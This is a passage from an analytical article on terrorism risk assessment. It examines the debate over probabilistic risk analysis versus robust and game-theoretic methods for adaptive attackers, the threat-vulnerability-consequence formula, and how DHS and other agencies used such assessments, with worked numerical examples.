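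The attacker might also be able to test both plans, and might choose A if he finds that both would work. He then uses A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The other 28% of the time, he finds that neither would work and does not attack. Brown and Cox calculate the lives saved only for the case in which he can test B but not A, but the rest of the table follows from their assumptions.

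| What the attacker can test | Probability of A | Probability of B | Expected deaths, no defence | Expected deaths, heavy defence against B | Expected deaths, light defence against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B only | 0.4 | 0.6 | 720,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.42 | 720,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Heavy defence against A is the worst of the three options in every row, and leaves at least 450,000 expected deaths.

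A defender who does not know what the attacker can test cannot tell which row applies, so the probability of attack A could be 0, 0.3 or 0.4. Brown and Cox call the set of all probabilities consistent with the defender's knowledge an uncertainty set. They recommend the robust decision, the option whose worst expected loss over that set is smallest. Here the robust decision is to split the defences, because light defence against both attacks leaves at most 144,000 expected deaths, while heavy defence against B could leave as many as 342,000.

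They leave out a fourth case, in which the attacker can test A but not B. He would then use A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7. The expected deaths are the same as in the bottom row, so splitting is still the robust decision.

Some research cannot change the attacker's choice. Suppose testing could only move B's chance of success from 0.6 to either 0.4 or 0.8, and A's from 0.3 to either 0.25 or 0.35. Even after the worst result for B and the best for A, B would have the better odds, so the attacker would choose B whatever he learned. Brown and Cox conclude that heavy defence against B is then correct, and that the research is worth nothing to either side. The defender needs to know only whether anything the attacker might find out could change his choice.

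The article misstates some of its own numbers. It gives the possible probabilities of attack A as 0.3, 0.4 or 1, although the pairs listed just before include 0 and not 1, and it swaps the success probabilities of A and B in two places. These slips do not affect the comparison between the defences. A more important mistake is its claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can test both plans. An attack is least likely then, but the attacks that happen always succeed, so with no defence the expected deaths are 720,000, compared with 600,000 when the attacker can test nothing.

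### Which method does the example defeat?

A defender can reach the same recommendation with ordinary probabilities. Let *q* be the probability that the attacker can test B, and suppose that otherwise he can test nothing. Heavy defence against B leaves 60,000 + 120,000*q* expected deaths, and splitting leaves 120,000 + 24,000*q*, so splitting is better if *q* is above 0.625. If instead he can test either both plans or neither, splitting is better if the probability that he can test both is above about 23%.

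The robust rule is more cautious than this because it depends only on the worst case. Suppose the defender thinks it equally likely that the attacker can test B and that he can test nothing. Heavy defence against B leaves 120,000 expected deaths on average and splitting leaves 132,000, but the defender would still split under the robust rule, accepting 12,000 more expected deaths. That could be reasonable if there were no basis for the even odds. If all three rows of the table are equally likely, splitting also leaves fewer expected deaths on average, 136,000 compared with 194,000 for heavy defence against B.

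It is also odd to call the losing method traditional PRA. Brown and Cox get their probability of 1 for plan B by assuming that the attacker maximises his chance of success, so it comes from a decision model, the kind of model the committee had asked for. DHS's experts would probably have spread their probabilities over both plans, as they did in the 2006 assessment. If they had accepted the stated chances of success and given A more than a 20% chance of being chosen, they would have split the defences without thinking about tests. The harm in this example comes from false certainty, which elicited probabilities might have avoided.

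Parnell's tree would also have led to splitting the defence, though for a different reason. Its attacker maximises deaths, so he would respond to a heavy defence against B by using A, with 300,000 expected deaths. If the defender split the defence, the attacker would use B, with 120,000 expected deaths.

Brown and Cox concede much of this. They write that the problem does not come from using "expert judgments of probabilities per se", and that analysts could model what the attacker may learn with decision trees or game trees. They object that analysts skip this step and assign probabilities based on their own information. Since Ezell and colleagues count decision trees as a form of PRA, the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. The example is a valid objection to any analysis that leaves out what the attacker may learn, including the 2006 tree, where none of the 17 stages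 allowed a group to discover something and reconsider.

Modelling the attacker's information is harder when he is also trying to predict the defender. His actions depend on what he thinks the defender will do, which depends on what he thinks the defender expects of him, and so on. Brown and Cox regard this regress as a fundamental difference between people and machines. Rios and Rios Insua propose following the regress only as far as the defender has information, then ending it with a deliberately vague probability.

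They illustrate this with a decision about whether to put undercover marshals on all flights, which hijackers could not observe. The defender thinks there is an 80% chance that the attacker is sophisticated and works out what the defender is likely to do, and a 20% chance that the attacker is of a kind whose reasoning the defender knows little about. The regress ends with the defender assuming that the sophisticated attacker could imagine the defender expecting a hijacking with any probability from 0 to 1. In 10,000 random draws of the attackers' aims and beliefs, the sophisticated attacker chooses to hijack a plane in 84% and the other kind in 39%, so the overall probability of a hijacking is 75%. Using marshals then scores 74.0 on the defender's 0-to-100 scale of outcomes, against 45.9 without them.

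The 75% depends on invented inputs. But on these figures marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempted hijacking is above about 31%, so the estimate could be badly wrong without changing the decision. Rios and Rios Insua recommend checking whether the decision would change, and collecting more intelligence if it depends on the vague probability at the end.

### Showing the attacker the defences

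If attackers act on what they learn, a defender can sometimes gain by giving them information. Brown and Cox suggest revealing credible information about defensive research and countermeasures, so that attackers expect to find fewer weaknesses worth exploiting. They apply this idea to the terrorism insurance that the US government has backed since the 2001 attacks. They argue that protecting infrastructure owners from losses weakens their incentive to invest in stronger systems and may leave more attractive targets. Rewarding owners for making their systems more resilient would show attackers that someone was finding and fixing weaknesses.

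In the two-plan example, testing makes an attack less likely but increases the expected deaths, so the example does not support the idea that better-informed attackers are good for the defender. An attacker who loses nothing by failing can always ignore information, so having it cannot reduce his chance of success.

Information can deter an attacker if failure would hurt him. Suppose he will try plan B only if it has at least a 50% chance of success, because a failed attempt would expose his group. Without a test, he puts the chance at 60%, so he attacks, and the expected deaths are 600,000. Now suppose he can run an imperfect test that will put the chance at either 80% or 40%, with equal probability. He attacks only if the result is 80%, so the probability of a successful attack is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the expected deaths fall to 400,000. Disclosure is therefore more promising against a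 small group with a few trained people than against one that can keep trying after it fails.

A defender can also use visible defences to mislead. In another example from Rios and Rios Insua, the defender has secretly divided resources equally between two sites and believes that the attacker overestimates the first site's share. The attacker will see any resources the defender now moves. Rios and Rios Insua calculate that the defender should move 15% of the total from the first site to the second, leaving 35% and 65%. The move fits the attacker's mistaken belief that the first site had plenty to spare, and in the model there is a 94% chance that he attacks the second site, which is now the stronger one. The chance of a successful attack falls from 50% to about 37%.

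If the defender has misread the attacker, and the attacker chooses the first site, the attack succeeds 65% of the time. Moving much more than 15% would also reveal that the first site had become the weaker one. So the defender's advantage depends on a guess about the attacker's beliefs, which is the sort of judgement Brown and Cox distrust.

### The replies

Ezell and Collins (2011) replied in a one-page *Letter to the Editor* in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*. Andrew Collins had co-authored the 2010 article. Brown and Cox quoted several of the letter's objections in a response.

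One objection was that Brown and Cox, like the committee, had overlooked the "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot do this when the terrorists know more than the analysts. The attacker may be able to distinguish between possibilities that look the same to the defender, and the defender may then have no well-defined probability for what the attacker will do.

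This goes too far. In Brown and Cox's own example, the defender does not know the result of the attacker's test, but they still correctly calculate a 60% chance that the attacker will use plan B. A poker player can estimate the chance that an opponent will fold without seeing the opponent's cards. The defender needs a list of the things the attacker might learn, with some idea of how likely each is. The objection stands when the defender has no such list, which must be common with terrorists.

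Ezell and Collins also complained that "simple toy examples" did not prove that the proposed methods would scale up to a real terrorism assessment. Brown and Cox replied that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They were right, and the claim they were attacking was general, but a counterexample to PRA is no evidence that the robust methods they proposed would work on a tree with a billion paths. The original article does say that for many uncertainty sets a robust decision is easier to compute than one that maximises expected utility. Drawing up the uncertainty set is harder, because somebody has to list everything the attacker might find out.

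The two sides also argued about a crisis-warning system developed by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Ezell and Collins cited its standards of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation that found very simple models came close to these figures using past events and a few fixed facts, such as a country's population and whether it had mountains. Such models would miss the start and end of every conflict. The finding is a good reason not to be impressed by the standards, but it concerns statistical models and does not show that human experts are worse than chance.

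To support that claim, Brown and Cox returned to the attacker who picks the middle of the list. They wrote that any estimate can be "strictly less accurate than a purely random guess" if the adversary uses it to decide where to attack. Because the argument depends on the adversary using the estimate, it is a good reason to keep a ranking secret but a weak reason to think a secret ranking is worthless.

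In *Danger Zone*, a review of terrorism risk methods, Rassler, Clark and Morrow (2025) make a similar point. They write that the criticism assumes attackers know how the defender's analysts assign probabilities, and that it implies nobody should calculate probabilities at all. They prefer a Bayesian approach, in which an analyst gives each possible state of the world a prior probability, updates these probabilities on the evidence, and calculates the average loss from each action the defender could take.

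Their objection works against the ranking examples but misses the two-plan example, where the attacker never sees the defender's estimate. Brown and Cox also do not conclude that all probabilities are useless, since their own robust method uses them. But the Bayesian approach can handle the two-plan example if the analyst includes what the attacker can test among the possible states of the world. The 62.5% threshold comes from that calculation. An analyst who doesn't think to include this will still defend heavily against plan B.

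## Does threat times vulnerability times consequence measure terrorism risk?

The product formula has no place for what an attacker may learn, so an analyst who uses it cannot allow for that. Ezell and colleagues call the formula's result "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk".

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, made four objections. The formula ignores correlations among its factors, the risks it estimates cannot simply be added together, a defender cannot use its scores to find the best way to divide a budget, and its terms are subjective and ambiguous.

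### When threat and vulnerability go together

Suppose a company has two sites. The first has a 0.8 chance of being attacked this year, and an attack there would succeed with probability 0.8. At the second, both figures are 0.2. The average threat and average vulnerability are both 0.5, so their product is 0.25, but the average chance of a successful attack is (0.64 + 0.04) ÷ 2, or 0.34. If the two vulnerabilities were swapped, so that attackers favoured the better-defended site, the average chance would be only 0.16.

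Both patterns are plausible. Attackers look for weak targets, which pushes the true risk above the product of the averages, and defenders guard the places they think attackers want, which pushes it below. Correlation can also reverse a ranking. If a second company's sites all have a threat and a vulnerability of 0.55, its risk is 0.30. The first company looks safer because its averages multiply to 0.25, but its true risk is 0.34. Brown and Cox told Ezell that a reversal like this was enough to disprove the claim that the formula is a useful guide to spending on defence.

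The formula gives the right answer in this example if vulnerability means what Ezell and colleagues define it to mean, the chance of success *given* an attack. In the first company, 80% of attacks hit the weak site, so the chance that an attack succeeds is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Multiplying this by the average threat of 0.5 gives 0.34, which is correct. The error comes from averaging vulnerability over the sites instead of over the attacks.

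The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took nearly this position. It accepted that the three factors were a suitable way to break down risk and that conditional probabilities could in principle capture the links between them. But it concluded that multiplying the factors was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because a choice that affects one factor also changes the others. If the company strengthens its weak site, attackers may go elsewhere, making both the 0.5 and the 0.68 out of date.

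### An attacker who waits

In one of Brown and Cox's examples, an attack's chance of success varies from day to day, and the attacker strikes only when that chance reaches some minimum. A more patient attacker sets a higher minimum. For illustration, suppose the chance changes every month and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

| Attacker's minimum chance of success | Average time between attacks | Share of attacks that succeed | Successful attacks per year |
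|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 50% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 months | 75% | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 months | 95% | 1.14 |

Vulnerability ranges from 50% to 95% even though the defences are the same in every row, so it depends on the attacker as well as the target. A patient attacker is the most dangerous if he can strike only once, but a hasty one does more harm if he can strike repeatedly.

The formula still gives the right yearly total in each row, as long as the analyst estimates threat and vulnerability for the same attacker. In practice, different experts may supply the two numbers. Engineers who tested the site in randomly chosen months would report a vulnerability of 50%. If intelligence analysts correctly expected 1.2 attacks a year from the patient attacker, multiplying the two numbers would give 0.6 successful attacks a year, about half the true figure. The error would be far larger for a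 gate that is open one day in a hundred, because its average vulnerability is 1% but an attacker who waits for that day always gets in.

This limits the defence that the formula is only a first-order indicator. An error of a third or a half hardly matters when experts' estimates differ tenfold, but the formula is off by a factor of 100 when the attacker waits until the gate is open.

Brown and Cox add a version in which the attacker knows the defender's estimate. He takes it as the upper limit on his chance of success and attacks when his chance reaches half of it, so a defender who estimates 80% will face an attack at 40%. They conclude that the estimate will always be twice the chance that triggers an attack. This is true if the chance rises gradually and he attacks as soon as it reaches 40%. If it jumps around between 0 and 80%, he will often attack when it is above 40%, and 60% of his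 attacks will succeed.

### Elite and ordinary attackers

The other example uses invented records of 2,111 attacks. The defender sees only the bottom row of the table, but the attackers know that only some of them are well trained.

| | Attack A: successes | Attack B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
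| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender can improve the defences against only one type of attack. Elite and ordinary attackers both succeed more often with B than with A. A looks about four times as likely to succeed overall only because elite attackers made most of the A attacks, while ordinary ones made nearly all of the B attacks. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

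If better defences against A drove every attacker to B, the defender would expect 11% of the 2,111 attacks to succeed, or about 230. If each group kept its own success rate for B, 1,029 would succeed, up from 615 before the shift. Brown and Cox say that the success rate would roughly double for each type of attacker, but that is true only of the attacks that move from A to B. Ordinary attackers mostly use B already, so their successful attacks would rise only from 105 to 110, and the elite would account for nearly all of the increase.

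The example does not explain why elite attackers chose A 1,000 times out of 1,011 if B works so much better. Perhaps good opportunities for B are rare, or a successful A does more damage. If they used B only on the few occasions when conditions were ideal, they would succeed less than 91% of the time after being forced to switch to it. So the example proves that a pooled success rate can mislead a defender, but it does not establish that defending against A would backfire. An analyst who knew about the two groups could apply the formula to each and add the results, but Brown and Cox's defender does not know that there are two groups.

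### Adding up risks and spending a budget

Cox's objection about addition follows from his objection about correlation. Suppose a successful attack on either of the company's first two sites would cost $100 million. Their separate risks are $64 million and $4 million, which add up to $68 million. If an analyst treats them as one facility with a potential loss of $200 million and an average threat and vulnerability of 0.5, the risk is $50 million, even though grouping the sites should not change the total.

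A more basic objection is that the size of a risk does not show how much a defender can reduce it with a given budget. Guards might save $500,000 a year at a site with a risk of $10 million, and the same guards might save $2 million a year at a site with a risk of $4 million. A defender who ranked sites by risk would send the guards to the first site, even though they would save more at the second.

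The obvious remedy is to calculate the risk with and without each defence. Kantor (2019), in *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, does this by adding a variable for the defences in place to the formula. Mitchell and Decker's *Applying Risk-based Decision-making Methods/Tools to U.S. Navy Antiterrorism Capabilities* describes a similar, earlier attempt by the US Navy. Experts placed the threat, vulnerability and consequence of each scenario in one of five bands, then judged how far each proposed measure would lower them. Dividing the reduction in risk by a rough cost gave a ranking of 21 options. Mitchell and Decker wrote that security risk could be "measured in essentially the same way as other risks".

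The bands lose a lot of information. One covered any chance of a successful attack from 65% to 90%, so a measure that cut the chance from 89% to 66% would leave the scenario in the same band, while one that cut it from 66% to 64% would move it down a band. The experts also rated threats relative to a "typical" scenario, which is enough to rank the options but not to show whether any is worth its cost.

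*Risk‐Based Decision Making for Terrorism Applications* (Dillon, Liebe and Bestafka, 2009) describes a more elaborate Navy model, the anti-terrorism risk-based decision aid (ARDA). It covered 15 kinds of attack on 160 types of facility at two installations, and the analysts used it to compare hundreds of combinations of 22 protective measures. This improves on ranking measures one at a time, because two measures may overlap. But 22 measures can form more than four million combinations, so the analysts examined only a small fraction.

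Cox's comment in the same issue, *Improving Risk‐Based Decision Making for Terrorism Applications* (2009), called ARDA a "useful point of departure" but listed things any such scoring system could miss, including uncertainties that affect several targets at once and attackers' responses to the defences. Cox argued that in some simple situations, using the scores could increase the risk by giving attackers valuable information, or reduce it less than a method that optimises the whole set of defences.

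For example, suppose a group is certain to attack one of two piers and succeed. The loss would be $100 million at the first and $90 million at the second, and experts put the chance of an attack on the first at 60%. The Navy can either halve the loss at one pier or cut it by 30% at both.

| Defence | Saving, using the experts' probabilities | Loss if the attacker sees the defences and does the most damage |
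|---|---|---|
| None | – | $100 million |
| First pier | $30 million | $90 million |
| Second pier | $18 million | $100 million |
| Both piers | $28.8 million | $70 million |

The score narrowly favours the first pier. Protecting both piers adds $1.2 million to expected losses if the experts are right but saves $20 million if the attacker adapts, so most officials would presumably protect both. But they would see this trade-off only if someone had calculated the last column.

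Dillon and Liebe (2009) replied in two pages in *Invited Response to Cox's Comment*. Later that year, in *Game Theory and Risk Analysis*, Cox (2009) faulted scoring models for treating an attacker's decision as a random variable or as an uncertain property of the target. Cox wanted models to separate the attacker's choices from chance events, as Parnell's tree does, but still thought risk analysis was well suited to estimating what would follow from each pair of choices by attacker and defender.

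### What the numbers mean

Cox's fourth objection was that the terms are ambiguous. The National Research Council's 2010 review gives an example. DHS staff showed the reviewers a "Regional Vulnerability Index" for a downtown area of Chicago, using invented data. The index was 52.48 before some hypothetical security improvements and 68.78 after them, which the staff described as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The reviewers could not tell whether this meant 31% lower expected losses, 31% fewer casualties or something else. They pointed out that if the scores were accurate only to within 20%, the true score could have been higher before the improvements than after.

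The 31.06% is the increase in the index, which experts built from ratings of fences, gates and other protections. A 31% higher protection score need not mean that attacks are 31% less likely to succeed.

Better definitions can fix much of this. In *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis*, Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy (2007) had already derived a similar formula "with clear meanings assigned to each parameter", and the definitions that Ezell and colleagues use are also clear. But a clear definition does not make a quantity measurable, and Kantor notes that none of the three factors is a physical characteristic that anyone could measure precisely.

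### Which faults need an adversary?

Several of these faults also arise in budgeting for other uncertain hazards, as Cox (2009) argues in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*. Suppose a health agency can afford two of three programmes. The first two would each save 100 lives if a new vaccine technology works, and it has a 50% chance of working. The third has an independent 50% chance of saving 90 lives. If the agency ranked the programmes by expected lives saved, it would choose the first two and have a 50% chance of saving nobody. Replacing the second with the third lowers the expected number of lives saved from 100 to 95 but cuts the chance of saving nobody to 25%.

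Risk matrices, tables that turn ratings of frequency and severity into priorities, have a similar weakness. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, lists terrorism among their uses. Suppose a matrix rates a hazard "medium" if its probability is above 50% or its loss is above $50 million, and "low" otherwise. A 70% chance of losing $5 million is rated "medium", although the expected loss is only $3.5 million. A 35% chance of losing $40 million is rated "low", although the expected loss is $14 million. If the likelier hazards are usually less severe, such mistakes can be so common that a random ranking does better, according to the blog Eight to Late's (2009) account of Cox's proof. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, instead recommends simple quantitative models combined with managers' judgement.

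Floods also involve feedback between the factors. The National Research Council's review notes that better flood protection encourages building on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a flood comes. Yet the review also says that people have used the product formula for floods since the nineteenth century, and it rated DHS's models of natural hazards near the state of the art.

Unlike a river, though, an attacker can wait for a defense to weaken or switch targets after learning where the defenses are weak. Norman Rasmussen, who directed the Reactor Safety Study, recognized this problem as early as 1976. In a passage that the review quotes, he says that the study assumed failures were basically random, and that this assumption was "surely not valid" for deliberate human action.

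*Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) shows how much the assumption matters by measuring the same system in two ways. It uses the expected loss and, for an adversary, the largest loss regardless of probability. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of a $10 million failure, a 2% chance of a $50 million failure and a 1% chance of a $100 million failure. The expected loss is $4 million and the largest loss is $100 million. Halving the chance that the worst failure happens by accident reduces the expected loss to $3.5 million and leaves the largest loss unchanged. The largest loss is too pessimistic a measure if the worst failure is very hard to cause on purpose.

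GIT Security's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis*, a notice of a special issue of *Risk Analysis* that reprinted most of these articles, points out that defenders can deter or deceive terrorists, but not hurricanes. The product formula counts deterrence only if someone lowers the threat figure when a defence is added.

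## What did governments do after the dispute?

DHS kept asking experts how likely attackers were to make each choice. For its second bioterrorism assessment, in 2008, it changed how experts gave their judgements and how it normalised the results, but it still used attack probabilities as inputs. It also assessed chemical weapons, and in 2008 it built on both assessments to produce a combined one that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The committee's final report, published that September, advised against using the bioterrorism method in its current form for chemical or radioactive threats.

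### The 2010 review

In 2010, the National Research Council reviewed six of the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) risk models and procedures. It found no methods "yet adequate for supporting DHS decision making" except those for natural disasters, because nobody had shown that the others were valid and reliable.

The reviewers accepted the models of natural disasters because analysts could test them. Even mature risk assessments are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more, as the reviewers noted, but flood and earthquake modellers have long records and can compare their predictions with what happened, so they know roughly how wrong those predictions may be. Nobody can do this for a bioterrorist campaign. The reviewers cited a 2009 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, which concluded that nobody can validate predictive models of rare events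 that have not occurred, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". By this standard, a decision tree or game that predicts attackers' choices is no better than an expert's probability. The reviewers did recommend models like Brown's for finding the disruptions to infrastructure that would do the most damage, which does not require forecasting what attackers will do.

DHS had also missed chances to test its models on events other than terrorism. Its infrastructure analysts projected the economic damage from Hurricane Ike in 2008 but never compared the projection with the actual damage, explaining that the storm had taken a different track from the one they modeled. The reviewers pointed out that the analysts could have rerun the model with the actual track.

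The reviewers had "serious doubts" about the bioterrorism model. They thought DHS was responding to the 2008 criticisms with small changes when the model needed much deeper ones. DHS still planned to represent adversaries with estimated probabilities, and the model required more estimates than the few relevant experts could justify.

The Department of Health and Human Services, which buys vaccines and drugs against biological weapons, declined to rely on any of the assessments from 2006 and 2008. Its main complaint was that DHS had sent it a document without the software or the main input data, so its staff could not change an assumption and see how the results differed. For example, they wanted to group all the attacks whose victims would need help breathing, because the same preparations would work against several agents. Bennett, who had managed the 2006 programme, told the reviewers that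 the Pentagon, the Food and Drug Administration and the White House Homeland Security Council were satisfied customers. The reviewers did not think this answered the health department's concerns.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), another part of DHS, had reduced its dependence on attack probabilities. It awarded more than $7 billion in homeland security grants in 2008, over half of it through programmes that used some risk analysis. FEMA set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant because it lacked the staff and time to estimate it. It weighted threat at 20% and consequences at 80%, and in some programmes it cut the threat weight to 10% so that the results would depend less on assumptions about terrorists. Consequences depended mostly on population, so the reviewers concluded that FEMA was roughly using population as a stand-in for risk, and told it to be open about this. The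 method lets officials avoid a hard judgement about attackers, but it makes little use of good intelligence when they have it.

### How officials used the assessments

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how DHS used the results of its own risk assessments. According to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 such assessments since 2004. The auditors reviewed all 12 of the department's relevant response plans and, as examples, seven of its systems for detecting or responding to attacks.

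| How DHS used the assessments | Response plans | Detection and response systems |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 2 | 1 |
| Indirectly or in part, according to officials | 7 | 5 |
| Not at all | 3 | 1 |

The middle row is weak evidence of use, because for all seven plans and three of the five systems, officials had no documents showing what the assessments had changed. For two of the three plans in the bottom row, officials told the auditors that they had not known about the assessments. The one system in the top row was BioWatch, which monitors the air for biological agents. DHS used the assessments to confirm that BioWatch could generally detect the most dangerous agents, so even here they seem to have supported an existing programme rather than led to a new one. In another audit, GAO found that DHS had chosen its priorities for the 2012 budget year without using risk information, partly because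 the initiatives were too different for it to compare their risks.

Even if the attack probabilities were as misleading as the critics believed, they probably did limited harm, because few of the decisions GAO examined clearly depended on them.

GAO recommended that DHS write down when and how its staff should use the assessments. DHS agreed, but in April 2016 its officials said they had put the guidance on hold indefinitely while they worked on new tools. They had identified 102 DHS programmes that could affect the risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorism, and were trying to estimate how much each could reduce that risk. This approach was closer to what Cox had asked for, because it would measure what a defence achieves as well as the size of the threat. GAO closed its recommendation as not implemented.

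The public record does not make clear whether DHS still produced the bioterrorism assessment in 2026. The latest public sign that the department still uses PRA is from 2023, when its science directorate briefed a National Academies committee on nuclear terrorism. The directorate listed PRA among several methods and said its choice of method depended on the request. Most of the other agencies that briefed the committee on nuclear terrorism relied on intelligence assessments, rankings or exercises.

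### The 2023 study of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism

Congress ordered a study of how analysts assess nuclear risks, and the National Academies published the first part in 2023. In the summary, they cite the 2008 report, among others, when they describe adaptive adversaries as "a significant challenge" for traditional risk methods. But they then list PRA, game theory and adversarial risk analysis together and conclude that different methods suit different situations, without taking a side in the dispute.

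Each method has a different weakness. According to the National Academies, the hard part of PRA is identifying scenarios and assessing their probabilities. Game theory is limited by what the analyst knows about the adversary's information, aims and resources. Adversarial risk analysis works best with a few well-understood opponents, such as North Korea, and would be hard to apply to opportunistic terrorists. The National Academies add that analysts usually assume an adversary is at least somewhat consistent, which may be reasonable for a state or an organised group but is less so for a lone attacker or an apocalyptic cult.

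The study's view of expert judgement is closer to DHS's position than the committee's was in 2008. In it, the National Academies reprint a finding from their 2016 report on the Fukushima nuclear disaster that expert elicitation can be used to "develop likelihood estimates" for terrorist attacks and to describe how attackers would adapt, though the estimates are subjective and may be very uncertain. In the second part, published in 2024, the National Academies advise analysts to make each probability conditional on earlier decisions by the United States and its adversaries, because reducing a vulnerability can change what an adversary does. Ezell and colleagues had made much the same point in 2010.

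The 2023 study also describes a bias that affects event trees. The National Academies cite an experiment in which people estimated the chance that a death in the United States had an unnatural cause. Separate estimates for accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes added up to about 70% more than a single estimate for all of them. In the 2006 tree, the probabilities at each event had to add up to 1, so dividing an option into smaller ones could not inflate the total. But it could have shifted probability towards the kinds of attack that analysts had divided most finely.

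The National Academies write that a single figure for the overall risk of nuclear terrorism "may have little or no policy relevance". Experts disagree even about whether the risk is rising or falling. The National Academies see more promise in narrower questions and in relative risks, such as how much each of several options would reduce the danger, but they point out that an analyst generally has to start from an absolute risk to compute a relative one. One exception is a comparison of two defences that work against the same attack without changing its probability. The probability then cancels out, and the better defence is the one that prevents more harm if the attack happens.

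### Planning for an attack without asking how likely it is

Regulators of nuclear plants rely on this idea. They define a fixed threat, known as a design basis threat, such as a certain number of attackers with certain weapons and help from an employee, and require each plant to be able to defeat it. Security staff test the defences with mock attacks or computer simulations. Suppose the mock attackers win 3 times out of 20, and a real success would cost $50 billion. The risk *conditional on* an attack is then 0.15 × $50 billion, or $7.5 billion, which can be calculated without estimating how often attacks happen. A new fence that cuts the attackers' wins to 1 in 20 would reduce that risk by $5 billion.

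DHS did something similar when it regulated chemical plants. According to the 2010 reviewers, it screened more than 29,000 sites holding dangerous chemicals and classed about 6,400 as high-risk, apparently based almost entirely on how many casualties an attack could cause. DHS also produces "material threat assessments", which estimate how many people a plausible attack with a given agent could expose. According to GAO, DHS and the health department signed a joint plan for these assessments in late 2012.

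Someone still has to choose which threat to prepare for. A regulator who tells plants to prepare for six attackers rather than twelve has decided that twelve are too unlikely, or too expensive, to plan for. That decision includes a rough, unstated judgement of probability. The National Academies report that some countries require no armed guards at nuclear sites, while others require a force that could fight off a substantial attack, and that researchers don't have a good understanding of how countries decide.

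A site that passes its tests may also be less secure than it looks. Attackers may find a weakness that the testers missed, and guards may be less alert on an ordinary day than during an inspection. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three alarmed fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee, where the United States keeps enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of bombs. To save money, the site had combined a new alarm system with the old one, and the combination produced about ten times as many false alarms.

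Conditional risk is least helpful to an official who has to choose between defences against different attacks. If two defences cost the same and the official picks the one that saves more per attack, the official is in effect assuming that the two attacks are equally likely.

### How probable would an attack have to be?

Officials can also turn the question round and ask how probable an attack must be for a defence to be worth its cost. This is the break-even probability:

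break-even probability = cost of the defence ÷ loss it would prevent if the attack happened

In 2006, von Winterfeldt and Terrence O'Sullivan analysed a suitable case with a decision tree, the anti-missile devices for airliners that Ezell and colleagues later used as an example. The table uses invented figures to show how the calculation works, and compares the devices with an invented programme for screening passengers at railway stations.

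| | Devices on airliners | Screening at stations |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $500 million | $500 million |
| Loss from an attack without the defence | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Loss from an attack with the defence | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Loss prevented per attack | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| Break-even probability per year | 6.25% | 25% |

An official who is sure that the yearly chance of a missile attack is well below the break-even point of 6.25% can reject the devices without settling on an exact figure. A method from Martin Hellman, who has tried to estimate the risk of nuclear war, could help. As the National Academies describe it, he begins with a probability that is clearly too high, 1% a day, and one that is clearly too low, one in a million a year. He then moves each bound towards the other, a factor of ten at a time, until he can no longer easily rule out the values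 between them. If this method put the chance of a missile attack between 0.01% and 1% a year, the range would be very wide but entirely below the break-even point.

The calculation still depends on how attackers react. The 6.25% figure holds if they fire their missiles anyway. If the devices made them give up, each attack prevented would save the full $10 billion, and the break-even probability would fall to 5%. If they all bombed unprotected stations instead, the saving would be $6 billion, and the break-even probability would rise to 8.3%. So the method still relies on an uncertain judgement about attackers, although in this example that judgement matters much less than the one it replaces.

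Break-even probabilities are most useful when there is good evidence about how common attacks are. In *Hardly Existential*, Mueller and Stewart (2010) argue that the risk to life from terrorism in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia is low enough to count as "acceptable" by criteria regulators widely use. They cite estimates that al-Qaeda's core had between 150 and about 500 members, and a secret 2005 report in which the FBI and other agencies said they had found no true al-Qaeda sleeper cells in the United States. If they are right, many defences against ordinary attacks would fail a break-even test.

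Officials have much weaker evidence about the largest attacks. Suppose a biological attack would cost $1 trillion, and a programme costing $500 million a year would halve the loss. The programme would break even if the probability of an attack were 0.1% a year, or one attack in a thousand years. Twenty years without such an attack cannot show that the risk is below this, because even at 3% a year there would be a 54% chance of no attack in that time. For this kind of attack, officials again have to ask experts or assume the worst.

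Some programmes have benefits even if nobody attacks. The 2010 reviewers noted that health departments which had received federal money to prepare for emergencies had become better at handling sudden health crises of any kind. If a programme costs $500 million a year and saves $450 million a year in ordinary outbreaks, its protection against attacks has to be worth only the remaining $50 million, so its break-even probability is a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

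Break-even probabilities do not show which of two defences to buy. The devices in the table have the lower break-even probability, but if the yearly chance of a missile attack is 3% and the chance of a station bombing is 30%, the devices save $240 million a year and the screening saves $600 million. Both programmes cost $500 million, so only the screening is worth its cost. The devices save four times as much per attack, so the screening is the better choice whenever a bombing is more than four times as likely as a missile attack.

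Experts may find that ratio easier to judge than either probability, as Ezell and colleagues argued. But it would not show whether either programme is worth buying. It could also change once the airliners had their devices, because some attackers might attack the stations instead.

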